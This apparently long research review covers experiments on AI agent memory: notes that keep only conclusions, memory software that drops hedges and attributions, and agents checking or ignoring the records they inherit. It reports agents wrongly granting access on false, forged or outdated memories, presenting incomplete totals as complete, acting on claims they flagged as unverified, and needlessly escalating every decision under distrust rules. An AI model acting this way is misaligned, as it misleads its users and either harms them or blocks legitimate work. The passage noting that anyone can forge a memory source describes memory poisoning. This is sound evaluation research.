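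Opus had always abstained on the shopping problems when it could answer in prose, but here it put the wrong time on its answer line in 49 percent of trials. It never did so when the note was blank. It marked the wrong time as unverified in every case, which would warn a person but have no effect on a booking program that reads only the time. So whether a model abstains depends on the task as well as on the model.

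Kwon also used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which a program scores an agent by comparing the final state of a shop's database with the correct one. In 12 cases, the customer wanted to exchange or modify one item. The source was the customer's specification, which the agent could match against the catalogue. The conclusion was the exchange an agent had already chosen. Across eight models, agents took the right action after a correction in 76 percent of trials with the specification and 6 percent with the conclusion. An old conclusion was not clearly worse than a blank note in this test, because some models acted wrongly with either. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, took a wrong action in 92 percent of trials with a blank note.

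In another version, the agent had to act and could transfer the customer to a human. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the transfer in 85 to 100 percent of trials. GPT-4o mini and three Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters, made the wrong exchange in 78 to 96 percent. Kwon then removed the transfer option. Without it, Grok made the wrong exchange in 92 percent of trials, GPT-5.4 in 79 percent, Gemini in 47 percent and Opus in 4 percent. Opus usually refused to act. There were only 12 underlying cases, so the exact percentages could easily shift, but removing the transfer option had too large an effect to be explained by a few odd cases.

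Even models that readily abstain in prose may not notice that they lack a record when the task calls for action. Kwon removed Opus's record of its own shots in a simplified game of Battleship. Opus then repeated earlier shots 91 percent of the time, and its average score fell from 6.75 hits per game to 0.38. In eight games it never mentioned that it could not tell where it had fired.

### Notes that a model writes

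The zeros in the main experiment come from a template designed to delete the prices. Kwon tested whether ordinary memory software also deletes them by giving the shopping conversations to three existing systems, with Llama writing the memories.

Mem0, which extracts facts and stores them for later retrieval, allowed recovery in only 9 to 12 percent of trials, even when Opus read the result. It usually kept the prices, but they were hard to find among the other numbers. Its average memory contained 38 numbers that had not appeared in the conversation, some invented and others correct recalculations. A plain similarity search over the old messages did slightly worse. The conversation listed the prices once and repeated the wrong total many times, so the search tended to return the repetitions. Rewording the query to focus on the prices hardly helped.

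The third system, a running summary from the software library LangChain, improved considerably when a better model wrote the summary. In a smaller comparison with Llama as the reader, recovery was 38 percent when Llama wrote the summary and 88 percent when Sonnet did. When Sonnet both wrote and read the ordinary summary, recovery was 91 percent. It rose to 100 percent when Kwon used a one-paragraph prompt telling Sonnet to keep whatever the next session needs to recalculate the answer, and not to state the conclusion as established.

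Kwon gives too little weight to the 91 percent. Without special instruction, a capable model usually kept the two or three facts that a later correction would need. Summarising therefore doesn't have to produce notes that contain only conclusions, though the design of the system also matters, since Mem0 did not improve with Sonnet as the writer.

Almost everything in a short shopping problem matters, which makes the writer's job easy, so Kwon also built conversations of about 25 turns in which most details didn't matter. The amount of money depended on a dull detail, such as a tax exemption or a unit of measurement, surrounded by names, places and small talk. Llama wrote the notes and GPT-4o mini read them. As Kwon tightened the length limit, recovery from ordinary summaries fell from 46 percent to zero, while recovery with the source-first prompt stayed between 56 and 82 percent. With ordinary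 summaries, the reader repeated the wrong amount in up to 39 percent of trials, whereas it always abstained when it had no note. Kwon did not try a stronger writer on these conversations, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from using a small one.

### One wrong subtotal in a chain of totals

Agents often write a new summary from an old one. Kwon imitated this with a series of purchases. At each step the model received one more purchase, gave the total so far and passed a note of at most 200 characters to the next session. The first purchase included a $7 error.

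When the note held only the running total, the error spread to an average of 7.3 of 8 totals for Llama and 7.0 for Sonnet. This spread is expected, since each total includes the one before. Without the planted error, neither model made any mistakes, so repeated summarising did not itself create errors in this task. After eight steps, neither model recovered the correct final total when Kwon pointed out the error. They would have needed either the size of the error or the correct total, and the correction included neither.

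When the notes listed the purchases, the models could correct themselves only while the list fitted in the note. Recovery was 75 percent for Llama and 69 percent for Sonnet after four steps, and zero for both after eight. A longer note would have postponed the failure.

### What a stronger model adds

Kwon predicted that model capability would matter most when a note keeps part of the source, and reports confirming this with longer shopping lists. As the list grew, the gap in recovery between Opus and Llama rose from zero to 46 percentage points, then fell back to zero.

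The detailed results do not support that reading. The 46-point gap occurs at 14 items, where Opus recovered in every trial and Llama in 54 percent, but the note still contained all 14 items. At 16 items the note was missing one, and both models scored zero. The curve shows that Opus adds up a long list more reliably than Llama does, but it includes no case of a stronger model reconstructing missing information.

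The logic puzzles come closer to the prediction. Even the conclusion-only note for a puzzle kept a garbled clue that sometimes let a reader work out the answer. Grok succeeded in 50 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent when it had only the list of possible answers. Llama succeeded in 5 percent, which is no better than guessing. But Sonnet and Opus scored zero with these notes, so stronger models did not reliably do better here either. Recovery from source-first notes on τ-bench also did not rise consistently with capability. Llama 3.1 8B reached 96 percent, Opus 83 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 26 percent.

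More capable models were clearly better at reading a source that was present, as with the indirectly stated train times, and at defending it against a persistent user.

### Where keeping the source fails

A source-first note fails once the source is too long to fit in it. A 300-character note held about five items, and a 600-character note held about 14. If the note dropped any item, no model recovered the exact total in any trial.

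The models also failed to detect the omission. In all 96 trials that Kwon examined, Opus added up the items it could see and presented the result as the full total. This error may be harder to catch than a repeated $55, because the number is new and the arithmetic is correct. When a short label gave the number of items kept, such as "15 of 16", Opus flagged the gap or abstained in 94 of 96 trials. Llama flagged it in only 6.

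Kwon's other safeguard runs before any model reads the note, while the full conversation is still available. A program calculates the answer once from the note and once from the conversation, then compares the results. It caught all 456 incomplete notes. This check is possible because the answer to a shopping problem follows from a fixed formula. No such formula exists for checking whether a note about `round_price` still supports the diagnosis.

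Choosing what to keep is a separate difficulty. In one test, four purchases determined the total, but the conversation also listed things the customer had considered and not bought. A note that copied items in order until it was full became useless when there were eight of these unbought items. Counting the items in the note would not reveal the problem, because the note is full but holds the wrong ones. When a model selected the items with the source-first prompt, it scored 62 to 88 percent, but its task was easier because the conversation stated which items the customer had bought. An agent often has to choose before it knows which of its conclusions someone will later question.

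### Planted errors and recomputable answers

Kwon supplied the errors in nearly all of these trials, and models may be more likely to stick to a figure they were given than to one they produced. In a small check, Llama made ten mistakes of its own while adding longer lists. With the source, it corrected all ten. With only the conclusion, it corrected none, but it abstained every time instead of repeating the old total. Ten cases from one small model cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that planted errors exaggerate how often a model repeats an old answer, though not how much it needs the source to recover.

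The tasks' answers are also unusually easy to recompute. To estimate how common such material is, Kwon counted conversations in which a checkable value, such as a time or an amount, appears and then recurs. These made up 10 percent of general chat, 48 percent of conversations with tool use and 86 percent of logs of agents at work. Kwon treats these shares as lower bounds for memories with a compact source, but a value can recur without having one. A coding agent may mention the same timeout setting 20 times, while its reasons for choosing it are scattered over several test logs.

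Finally, the models had no way to look anything up. Kwon accepts that the problem does not arise if a system keeps the full transcript and can retrieve text from it. Many coding agents can also reopen a file or rerun a test. For these agents, the experiment shows what happens if they do not check, but not how often they would check.

### Agents with and without their earlier reasoning

Model developers have published a different comparison, between agents that can reread their own earlier reasoning and agents that cannot. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* and the Chinese developer MiniMax (2025), writing about its M2 model, report scores on customer service, web research and software repair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) covers puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, which created those games, ran a similar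 comparison on a newer model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model and benchmark | Earlier reasoning removed | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, τ-bench retail | 73.9% | 78.2% |
| MiniMax-M2, τ²-bench (customer service) | 64 | 87 |
| MiniMax-M2, BrowseComp (web research) | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| MiniMax-M2, GAIA (general assistance) | 67.9 | 75.7 |
| MiniMax-M2, xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 |
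| MiniMax-M2, SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3%, with compaction |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, ARC-AGI-3 semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6%, with compaction |

*DeepTool* (2026), which describes a method for training models to reason between tool calls, also reports that keeping the reasoning improved results on all seven of its benchmarks, including a gain of 3.2 percent on the mathematics test MATH500.

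The gains on the puzzle games are by far the largest, and they have two possible causes. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and lost the oldest part of its history once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, though it could still see its recent moves and brief notes about them. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of cutting off old history, but it does not give a separate score for each change. ARC Prize's comparison combines the same two changes. In its standard setup, GPT-6 Astra chose which notes to carry forward, so it worked from conclusions it had selected itself. At low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5 percent in that setup and 98.0 percent with its reasoning kept and compaction.

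These results are good grounds for keeping earlier reasoning, but they measure how well an agent performs, not whether anyone can correct it. In none of the comparisons did anyone plant a known error or point one out. An agent might score higher because it corrects more mistakes, makes fewer of them, or wastes less effort working out the same game again at each move. OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time thinking before each action and used about a sixth as many output tokens overall. MiniMax attributes part of its improvement to better self-correction but publishes only task scores.

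The developers also removed something different. In *DeepTool*, for example, the agent without its earlier reasoning still received the results of its tool calls, so it had the evidence but not its earlier interpretation, whereas Kwon's conclusion-only notes kept the interpretation and left out the evidence.

Retained reasoning may make some errors harder to correct, because it preserves wrong conclusions along with the grounds for them. Llama recovered from a vague correction only 4 percent of the time with its whole conversation in view. To test this on the puzzle games, an experimenter could plant a false rule in an agent's reasoning, let a later move contradict it, and count how often the agent drops the rule with and without the earlier text. None of the published comparisons includes such a test.

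## Experiments on how memory systems change the stated certainty of a claim

The notes in Kwon's shopping experiment recorded the old total as fact. A note could instead record that the total is "probably $55", or that a customer mentioned $55. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon tested how agents respond to such differences and whether memory software preserves them.

### Seven wordings of one false claim

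In the main task, an agent controls access to resources. Clearance has four levels (viewer, editor, admin and owner), and each resource requires one of them. The agent can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it cannot reliably determine the user's clearance. A user called Alice is only a viewer, but the agent's memory contains the false claim that she is an admin, and the agent has no other information about her. Kwon worded this claim in seven ways and placed each version directly in the prompt. The agents wrongly granted these shares of requests:

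| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, citing a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "probably an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
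| "a user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figure of 81 percent reflects the mix of requests. The false clearance would permit that share of them, so an agent that fully believed the claim would score 81 percent whatever model it ran on. When Kwon tested each access level separately, agents given the unhedged claim granted requests for editor and admin access and denied those for owner access. The rows for hedged claims are more informative, because the models could have granted just as many requests but mostly did not.

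Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident a claim sounds and not to where it came from. The table supports the finding about confidence better than the one about source. Adding "a user states" made little difference to four models, but it cut Haiku's wrong grants by almost half. Attributing the claim to the "system of record" could not have raised the rate, since the bare claim had already produced the maximum. Adding "a user thinks" reduced wrong grants to zero in all five models, including the three that had sometimes granted access on "probably". But "thinks" is a hedge as well as an attribution, so the test can't separate their effects.

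Kwon tested four forged sources, including an IT department and a security audit, and with each one all five models wrongly granted 83 percent of requests. Worryingly, no model challenged any of the sources. Anyone who can write to the memory can add a phrase citing one.

In a second task, an agent approved expenses against a remaining budget that its memory overstated. The flat, attributed and official versions again produced identical results: every model wrongly approved 38 percent of expenses, the maximum for that mix. Hedges worked less well than in the first task. "Probably" reduced Haiku's wrong approvals to 5 percent but Sonnet's only to 33 percent, and it had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. This may be because a model can still calculate with "probably around" a certain sum, whereas "probably an admin" contains no figure to use. A statement that nobody had ever reconciled the figure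 reduced wrong approvals to zero in four models and to 5 percent in Haiku.

Kwon tested a simpler explanation for these results, that agents tend to approve requests, by making Alice an admin and giving the agent a false claim that she was only a viewer. Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama denied her legitimate requests every time, so an unhedged false claim can make agents wrongly deny access as well as wrongly grant it. When the claim was hedged, Sonnet and Llama escalated her requests instead, while GPT-4o mini still denied them.

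Most of these runs used temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable. The percentages describe a few dozen constructed requests per model and are not estimates of how often deployed agents make such mistakes. At temperature 0.7 the broad pattern held, but Sonnet, which had never granted an unauthorised request when the claim was worded with "probably", did so 27 percent of the time.

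### Why "reportedly" passed as fact

Kwon compared three groups of hedges in the access task, and some prevented wrongly granted requests much better than others. The five models wrongly granted between 0 and 13 percent of requests on average when the hedges were "probably", "may" and "might". The range was 0 to 27 percent with explicit statements that nobody had checked, and 27 to 54 percent with hearsay, such as "someone said" or "rumor has it".

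The weakest hedge was "reportedly". When the note said Alice was "reportedly an admin", four of the five models granted 81 percent of requests, the same rate as when it stated this outright, and Llama granted 68 percent. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, the average for hearsay fell to 5 percent, but with GPT-5.4 mini it fell only to 41 percent. Other hearsay phrases affected some models more than others. For example, Sonnet granted no requests when the note used "I heard", but the phrase had no effect on Llama.

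The agents also wrote short reasons for their decisions. GPT-4o mini and Llama did not treat "reportedly" as a reason for doubt in any of 19 grants. Sonnet wrote in 18 of 19 that the clearance was unverified, but granted access anyway. Kwon counted these by searching for keywords, and a model's written reasons may not reflect how it decided. If the difference is real, clearer wording might help a model that overlooks the hedge, but a model that notices the problem and proceeds needs a stricter rule about when to act.

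### What memory software stores

An agent can respond to a hedge only if the hedge is stored in its memory. Kwon tested Mem0 and LangMem, LangChain's tool for extracting facts from conversations, on remarks about Alice's promotion. A third store, the control, kept each message word for word with the speaker's role. In all ten runs, both Mem0 and LangMem recorded that Alice was an admin without indicating that a user had merely mentioned it, which the control never did. When Mem0 used other models for extraction, that indication was lost in all five cases with Llama, four of five with Qwen and two of five with GPT-4o mini, which often kept wording such as "a user noted".

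None of the five versions of the remark contained an explicit hedge such as "probably" or "I think", although Kwon describes the stores as turning a hedged remark into a confident fact. One version was "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday". The stores dropped the speaker and the casual tone.

Keeping the original message word for word protected only one of the five models. Sonnet granted no unauthorised requests when it read the original message, but the other four granted 72 percent, the same rate as with the extracted record. Adding an "unverified" label to the original message lowered the rate for three of those four, but Qwen still granted 72 percent.

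Kwon did use real hedges with Zep, a hosted store that keeps facts in a graph and updates them over time. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into an unhedged fact in 12 attempts, but it did this to 11 of 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to someone. Zep also keeps the original message, but a search may not rank it above the unhedged version. A hedged claim was about as close to the unhedged claim as a confident paraphrase was, by the similarity measure that many stores use for retrieval.

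*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) reports a small test of Mem0 with genuine hearsay. Mem0 stored eight of the ten hedged remarks it was given, and a program that compares each memory with its source flagged five of the eight for losing some kind of qualification. In one case, "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" became a record that she was promoted in late July or early August 2026, which omitted that this was a rumour and added a date that was not in the remark. The program also wrongly flagged one of five confident remarks, so five out of eight is a rough figure.

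How often this happens depends on the material. Kwon found that 11 of 20 misleading memories from conversations written to contain hearsay had lost a hedge, an attribution or some other limit on the claim. Only two of 29 misleading memories of business emails had lost one, and most of the other 27 contained wrong or invented claims instead. One person did all the email labelling, and when they relabelled 40 items, they gave the same answer for only 70 percent.

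The largest test of memory writing, reported in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), concerns a related loss. It used 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim, such as where they live. In the other, the same claim comes only from a tool's output, an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never endorses it. Seven models then wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory products.

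The models left out 74 percent of the claims that the user had not endorsed. They stored 8 percent with that status intact, and 18 percent as if the claim had more authority than it did. So about two thirds of the stored claims lost the sign that they were unendorsed. This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and in the other one the model stored none of these claims. A low error rate can therefore result simply from a memory system leaving out many claims.

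### Lost qualifications in other summaries

Language models also drop qualifications when they summarise or rewrite text for people. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. When ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek or Llama 3.3 70B summarised medical abstracts, the share of texts with broad conclusions rose by 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

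Peters and Chin-Yee also compared language models' summaries of 100 medical articles with experts' summaries from the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. The measure is strict, since changing "was associated" to "is associated" is enough to count. The newest models in the study date from early 2025. In a survey reported in *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated scientific conclusions, including unqualified general ones, more highly than laypeople or experts did, which suggests one possible cause.

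In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty more directly by having five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A judge model that was not told which sentence was the original then picked the sentence in each pair that expressed more certainty. Rewriting a finding as a newspaper report changed its certainty in 44 to 75 percent of cases. Simple paraphrasing changed it in 38 to 64 percent of scientific sentences and 24 to 38 percent of radiology sentences.

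Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which lowered it more often than it raised it in the medical sentences. Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of news rewrites, compared with 75 percent for Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to make the same comparisons. The judge agreed with the group's average view more closely than a typical individual did, but people often disagreed with each other, so some of these changes are debatable.

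A summary can also drop a doubtful claim. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents and marked expressions such as "possible pneumonia". Three models either wrote a handoff summary for another clinician or rewrote the text for patients. With ordinary prompts, they kept only 33 to 55 percent of the marked conditions. Of those they kept, they preserved the original level of certainty in 34 to 46 percent and turned 38 to 45 percent into definite statements. More than a third of the marked expressions were plain denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so these figures cover denials as well as hedges.

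The models could often recognise a hedge when asked about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three, chose the correct level of certainty for 78 percent of short passages in a separate test by Du and colleagues. Kwon asked two Claude models whether stored memories would mislead a later reader. One missed 50 percent and the other 70 percent of the memories that a human labeller had marked as misleading. They often explained that the "core fact" had survived. This suggests that models lose hedges more because they treat them as unimportant than because they misunderstand them.

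Many memory systems store conversations, which may be especially vulnerable to changes in stated certainty. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges, though the size of the effect varied with how the model received the text.

### A remark that was once true

An agent can grant access wrongly even if nobody lies and the memory software makes no mistake. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentions Alice's promotion to admin before the topic changes. The promotion was real, but Alice has since gone back to being a viewer. In some conversations a later message reports this change, and both Mem0 and LangMem updated their records. Sonnet then made no wrong grants in 16 requests. In the others, Alice lost her admin role outside the conversation, so neither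 memory system received the correction. Sonnet wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69 percent) with Mem0's record and 12 of 16 (75 percent) with LangMem's.

This is an outdated claim rather than a lost hedge. Kwon writes that the stored fact gives no indication of its age, but one of Mem0's records dated the promotion to around June 19, 2026, and the agent still granted access. LangMem's record used the phrase "last week", which becomes misleading once the record is more than a few days old.

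### Labels and warnings

One remedy is to mark stored claims as unverified. Kwon tested a short label marking the value as unchecked and taken from an earlier record, and a stronger instruction not to trust the value and to escalate any decision that depended on it. The second half of this table comes from a separate run in which the memory was correct, so the agent should have made the decision itself instead of escalating it.

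| Model | False memory, no label: wrong grants | False memory, label: wrong grants | False memory, instruction: wrong grants | Correct memory, label: needless escalations | Correct memory, instruction: needless escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
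| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The label did not change how often two models wrongly granted requests, and it made the two Claude models escalate many decisions that they could safely have made. Its effect was also inconsistent. When Mem0 had written the false record, Sonnet granted 52 percent of requests with the label and Llama granted 28 percent, the reverse of their order in the table. The label had no effect when a task only required adding up a total, because the models used the number anyway.

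Kwon argues that a model can ignore a label next to a confident sentence because the label leaves the sentence intact, whereas doubt is harder to ignore when it is part of the claim. The budget task offers some support. A bracketed remark that the figure "was never reconciled" had no effect on GPT-4o mini, while a similar phrase in the seven-wordings test stopped all of its wrong approvals. However, the two tests differed in other ways, and the result for "reportedly" shows that a hedge inside the sentence can also fail.

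The instruction to distrust the memory prevented every wrong grant in the access task because the agents escalated everything. They almost had to, since they had been told to escalate any decision that depended on the memory and had no other information. Zhan and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they gave agents a general warning that memories may be unreliable. Across seven models, the warning cut unauthorised actions from 50 to 26 percent and authorised ones from 49 to 26 percent, so the agents became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

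Yet a different kind of label worked well in the same experiment. Zhan and colleagues marked each memory as "Authorized", "Attested" or "Unendorsed", according to what an agent may use it for. Unauthorised actions fell to 6 percent, and authorised ones rose slightly, to 54 percent. Describing the source in ordinary prose left unauthorised actions at 41 percent. The labels may have worked because they specified what the agent could do with a claim, whereas Kwon's label only marked a claim as doubtful. They also appeared on both good and bad memories, so an agent could tell the two apart. Even with these labels, one model, GPT-5.4 mini, took the unauthorised action in 33 percent of cases.

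Those labels were correct by design, but Zhan and colleagues also built a complete system in which one model wrote the memories and acted on them, while another worked out the labels. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and successful authorised ones went from 139 to 140. However, the system used a simple labelling rule: anything the user had said counted as authorised, and claims that came only from tools or the assistant did not. A user's mistaken or outdated remark about Alice would therefore count as authorised.

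### A second source

The agents in the access task had to choose between trusting their memory and refusing to decide. Kwon therefore gave three of the models (Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama) a staff directory, described it as authoritative and told them to check the memory against it. All three denied every request that Alice's real clearance did not allow, without escalating any, and granted legitimate requests when the memory and the directory agreed. Kwon reports that agents also followed the directory when the memory contained a flat claim and no warning.

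This is the most useful remedy in the paper and the easiest to explain, since it gave the agent the information it had been missing. However, the directory was always right, and the agent's prompt stated this. The test does not show what an agent would do if the directory were out of date or if there were no reason to trust one source over the other.

### Writing the doubt into the memory

The remaining option is to preserve the hedge when the system writes the memory. Kwon changed the extracting model's prompt, telling it to keep words such as "probably" and "a user mentioned" and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled one. For hedged hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45 to 10 percent and escalations rose from 35 to 70 percent. Confident statements stayed confident, and the agent acted on them correctly without escalating. This was a small test of a prompt, not a finished memory product.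 The prompt also offers no protection against lies stated confidently.

A larger test by Zhan and colleagues supports this. When they required the models to store a particular claim, the models gave it too much authority in 56 percent of the cases where the user had not endorsed it. Adding an instruction to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty and any endorsement reduced this to 10 percent. The models still stored about as many claims, so the improvement did not come from omitting them.

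Instructions have worked less well for ordinary summaries. When Du and colleagues asked models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the best result was the correct level of certainty for 63 percent of the conditions that the summaries kept. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty. Together, these instructions made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but around 40 percent of rewrites still changed it. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a general request for accuracy backfired, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion.

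Lowering the temperature does not reliably fix the problem either. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at temperature 0, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty.

The format of a hedge also affects whether it survives further compression. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon wrote 60 claims in two ways. One version put the source and degree of certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines labelled "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compressed each claim, along with seven unrelated notes, into a total of 25 or 12 words. In a separate call, the same model read only the compressed text and judged whether the claim still appeared as uncertain.

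With Haiku, the doubt survived in 30 percent of trials when it had labels and 14 percent when it was in brackets. With Sonnet, the figures were 56 and 41 percent. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running them on Haiku, and found almost the same difference. An earlier version with 10 claims had shown no clear effect, which is a reason for caution about the many small tests in this area.

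Making the note longer did not help with either model. Writing the doubt as a full sentence helped considerably with Haiku but not at all with Sonnet, so the best format may depend on the model compressing the note. Even with the full sentence, Haiku dropped the doubt in most trials, often because it dropped the whole claim. The length limits were also much tighter than is normal for an agent's summary, and the format made little difference at looser limits.

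This is compatible with the poor results for the "unverified" label, because the two experiments measured different things. A labelled field can help a doubt survive compression, but Kwon did not test whether an agent would act on that doubt. The fields also worked badly for some claims whose sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team placed responsibility for a client in Helsinki while the account plan placed it in Berlin, and the format had only one "SOURCE" line for the two sources. Kwon suggests allowing several sources for each claim, but has not tested this.

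## Experiments on whether agents check and revise what they inherit

An agent that inherits a claim can often look up the record behind it. Access to the record prevents a mistake only if the agent chooses to look and then revises the claim when the record contradicts it. Several experiments in 2026 tested one of these steps while holding the other fixed.

### Six memories and two checks

In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents more inherited claims than they could check. In the main scenario, an agent must respond to a business's declining figures. It inherits six one-line memories, each with a link to the archived record it came from. One memory is that a targeted discount had some success but hurt retention, and that the company should not use it again. On day 68, a newer record withdraws that prohibition, but the memory stays the same.

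On day 76 the agent may pick two memories and read the records behind them. On day 79 a competitor cuts its prices again, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent must choose one of five actions. Checking the discount memory is enough to discover the change, because the newer record appears directly beneath the old one. The agent has no other sign of the change.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked the discount memory, which contained a bad result and a prohibition, in 20 percent of episodes in the main run and 23 percent in a replication. Two memories chosen at random would have included it 33 percent of the time. The models checked the memory much more often when Nakayashiki removed the bad result and the prohibition, in 67 and 73 percent of episodes.

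In the main run, 77 percent of decisions followed the outdated prohibition, as did 75 percent in both the replication and a second scenario about choosing a supplier. Nakayashiki then kept the limit at two checks but replaced one of the agent's choices with the discount record. In the main run, this raised the number of decisions that agreed with the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150. Later runs produced gains of 61 to 89 percentage points, including 62 points on ten further models, seven of them open-weight. The 61-point gain came from the supplier scenario, whose text contained an inconsistent deadline. After Nakayashiki corrected the deadline, the gain was 73 points.

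The models had little trouble revising what they had inherited. Across the main run and the replication, all 69 decisions agreed with the current record when the models chose to read the discount record themselves, compared with only 3 of 231 when they did not. When the prohibition was still in force, reading the record made almost no difference to these six models, so the record's content mattered and not just the act of checking.

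The redirected check relied on knowing which memory was outdated, and a real agent would not know that. The experiment also does not show how often stored prohibitions go out of date. If nearly all of them are still valid, using two scarce checks elsewhere may be sensible. When the prohibition was valid but missing from the memory, the models broke it in 21 and 23 percent of episodes, so memories without warnings were worth checking too.

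The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the outdated memory every time in the corrected supplier scenario, so redirecting the check could not improve its result. Claude Sonnet 5 missed it in 24 percent of episodes in the main run but 64 percent in a later one, and Nakayashiki could not explain the change.

### What steers the checks

An earlier study by Nakayashiki found that agents concentrate their checks on memories that support the plan they already hold. Every constraint in that study was true, so the study could not show whether this habit did any harm. Psychologists have found a similar habit in people, who tend to test a hypothesis by looking where they expect it to hold, but the experiments do not establish why the models behave this way.

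The neglect depended heavily on how many checks the agent had. Nakayashiki varied the limit in the discount scenario:

| Checks allowed, out of six memories | Agent checks the outdated memory | Random choice would check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 67% |

Redirecting one check improved decisions by 77 points when the models had two checks, but by only 11 points when they had four. The models evidently would check the prohibition, but only as a low priority. An agent with hundreds of stored notes will rarely have time to check two thirds of them, so it may well leave such a prohibition unchecked.

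Adding dates to the agent's memories did not help. Nakayashiki put the date of the latest source record next to every memory, so the agent could see which records had changed since it inherited them. Checks of the outdated prohibition fell by 4 points, with an uncertainty range from an 11-point fall to a 3-point rise. Three of the six sources had changed, and the agent could not tell from the dates which change mattered.

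A one-sentence rule did help when it told agents to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the actions under consideration. Nakayashiki tested it in a memory store with three such memories, one of them outdated. With two checks, the agents checked the outdated memory in 99.7 percent of episodes, and the number of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. A similarly worded rule to prefer the oldest memories changed nothing. With a single check, the rule about limits and prohibitions raised the rate of checking the outdated memory from 0.3 to 44 percent, compared with 33 percent for a random choice among the three. Individual models ranged from 12 to 96 percent.

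The rule suited this test unusually well because the outdated constraint was also the one that blocked the tempting action. In another store, an agent could follow the same rule and use both checks on constraints that are still in force.

*Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, September 2026) examined how a memory store could direct an agent's single check. One experiment described two plans and marked the active one with a single character. Changing that character shifted where the agent used its check by 78 percentage points, almost as much as a full sentence assigning the plan did.

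Other experiments added a field specifying what the agent should verify first. The field contained either the target record's ID or a description of the kind of record to look for, one that could undermine a direction the agent was not planning to take. On six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the description worked better than the ID by 35 points. Claude Opus 5 checked the target in all 40 episodes with the description and in none with the ID. On nine other models, the advantage was 7 points, too little for Nakayashiki to conclude that descriptions work better for those models.

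Giving both the description and the ID could lead to less checking than giving only one. When the field contained the description followed by the ID, Opus 5 checked the target in 2 of 40 episodes. Across 72 generated scenarios, adding the ID lowered the rate of checking by about 41 points for Opus 5 and about 82 for Claude Fable 5.1. It raised the rate for Haiku 4.5 and hardly changed it for GPT-6 Astra. The description also affected decisions differently across models, moving Opus 5's choices towards the current record and Fable 5.1's away from it. A designer would have to test such a field on each model.

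### When a check is worth its cost

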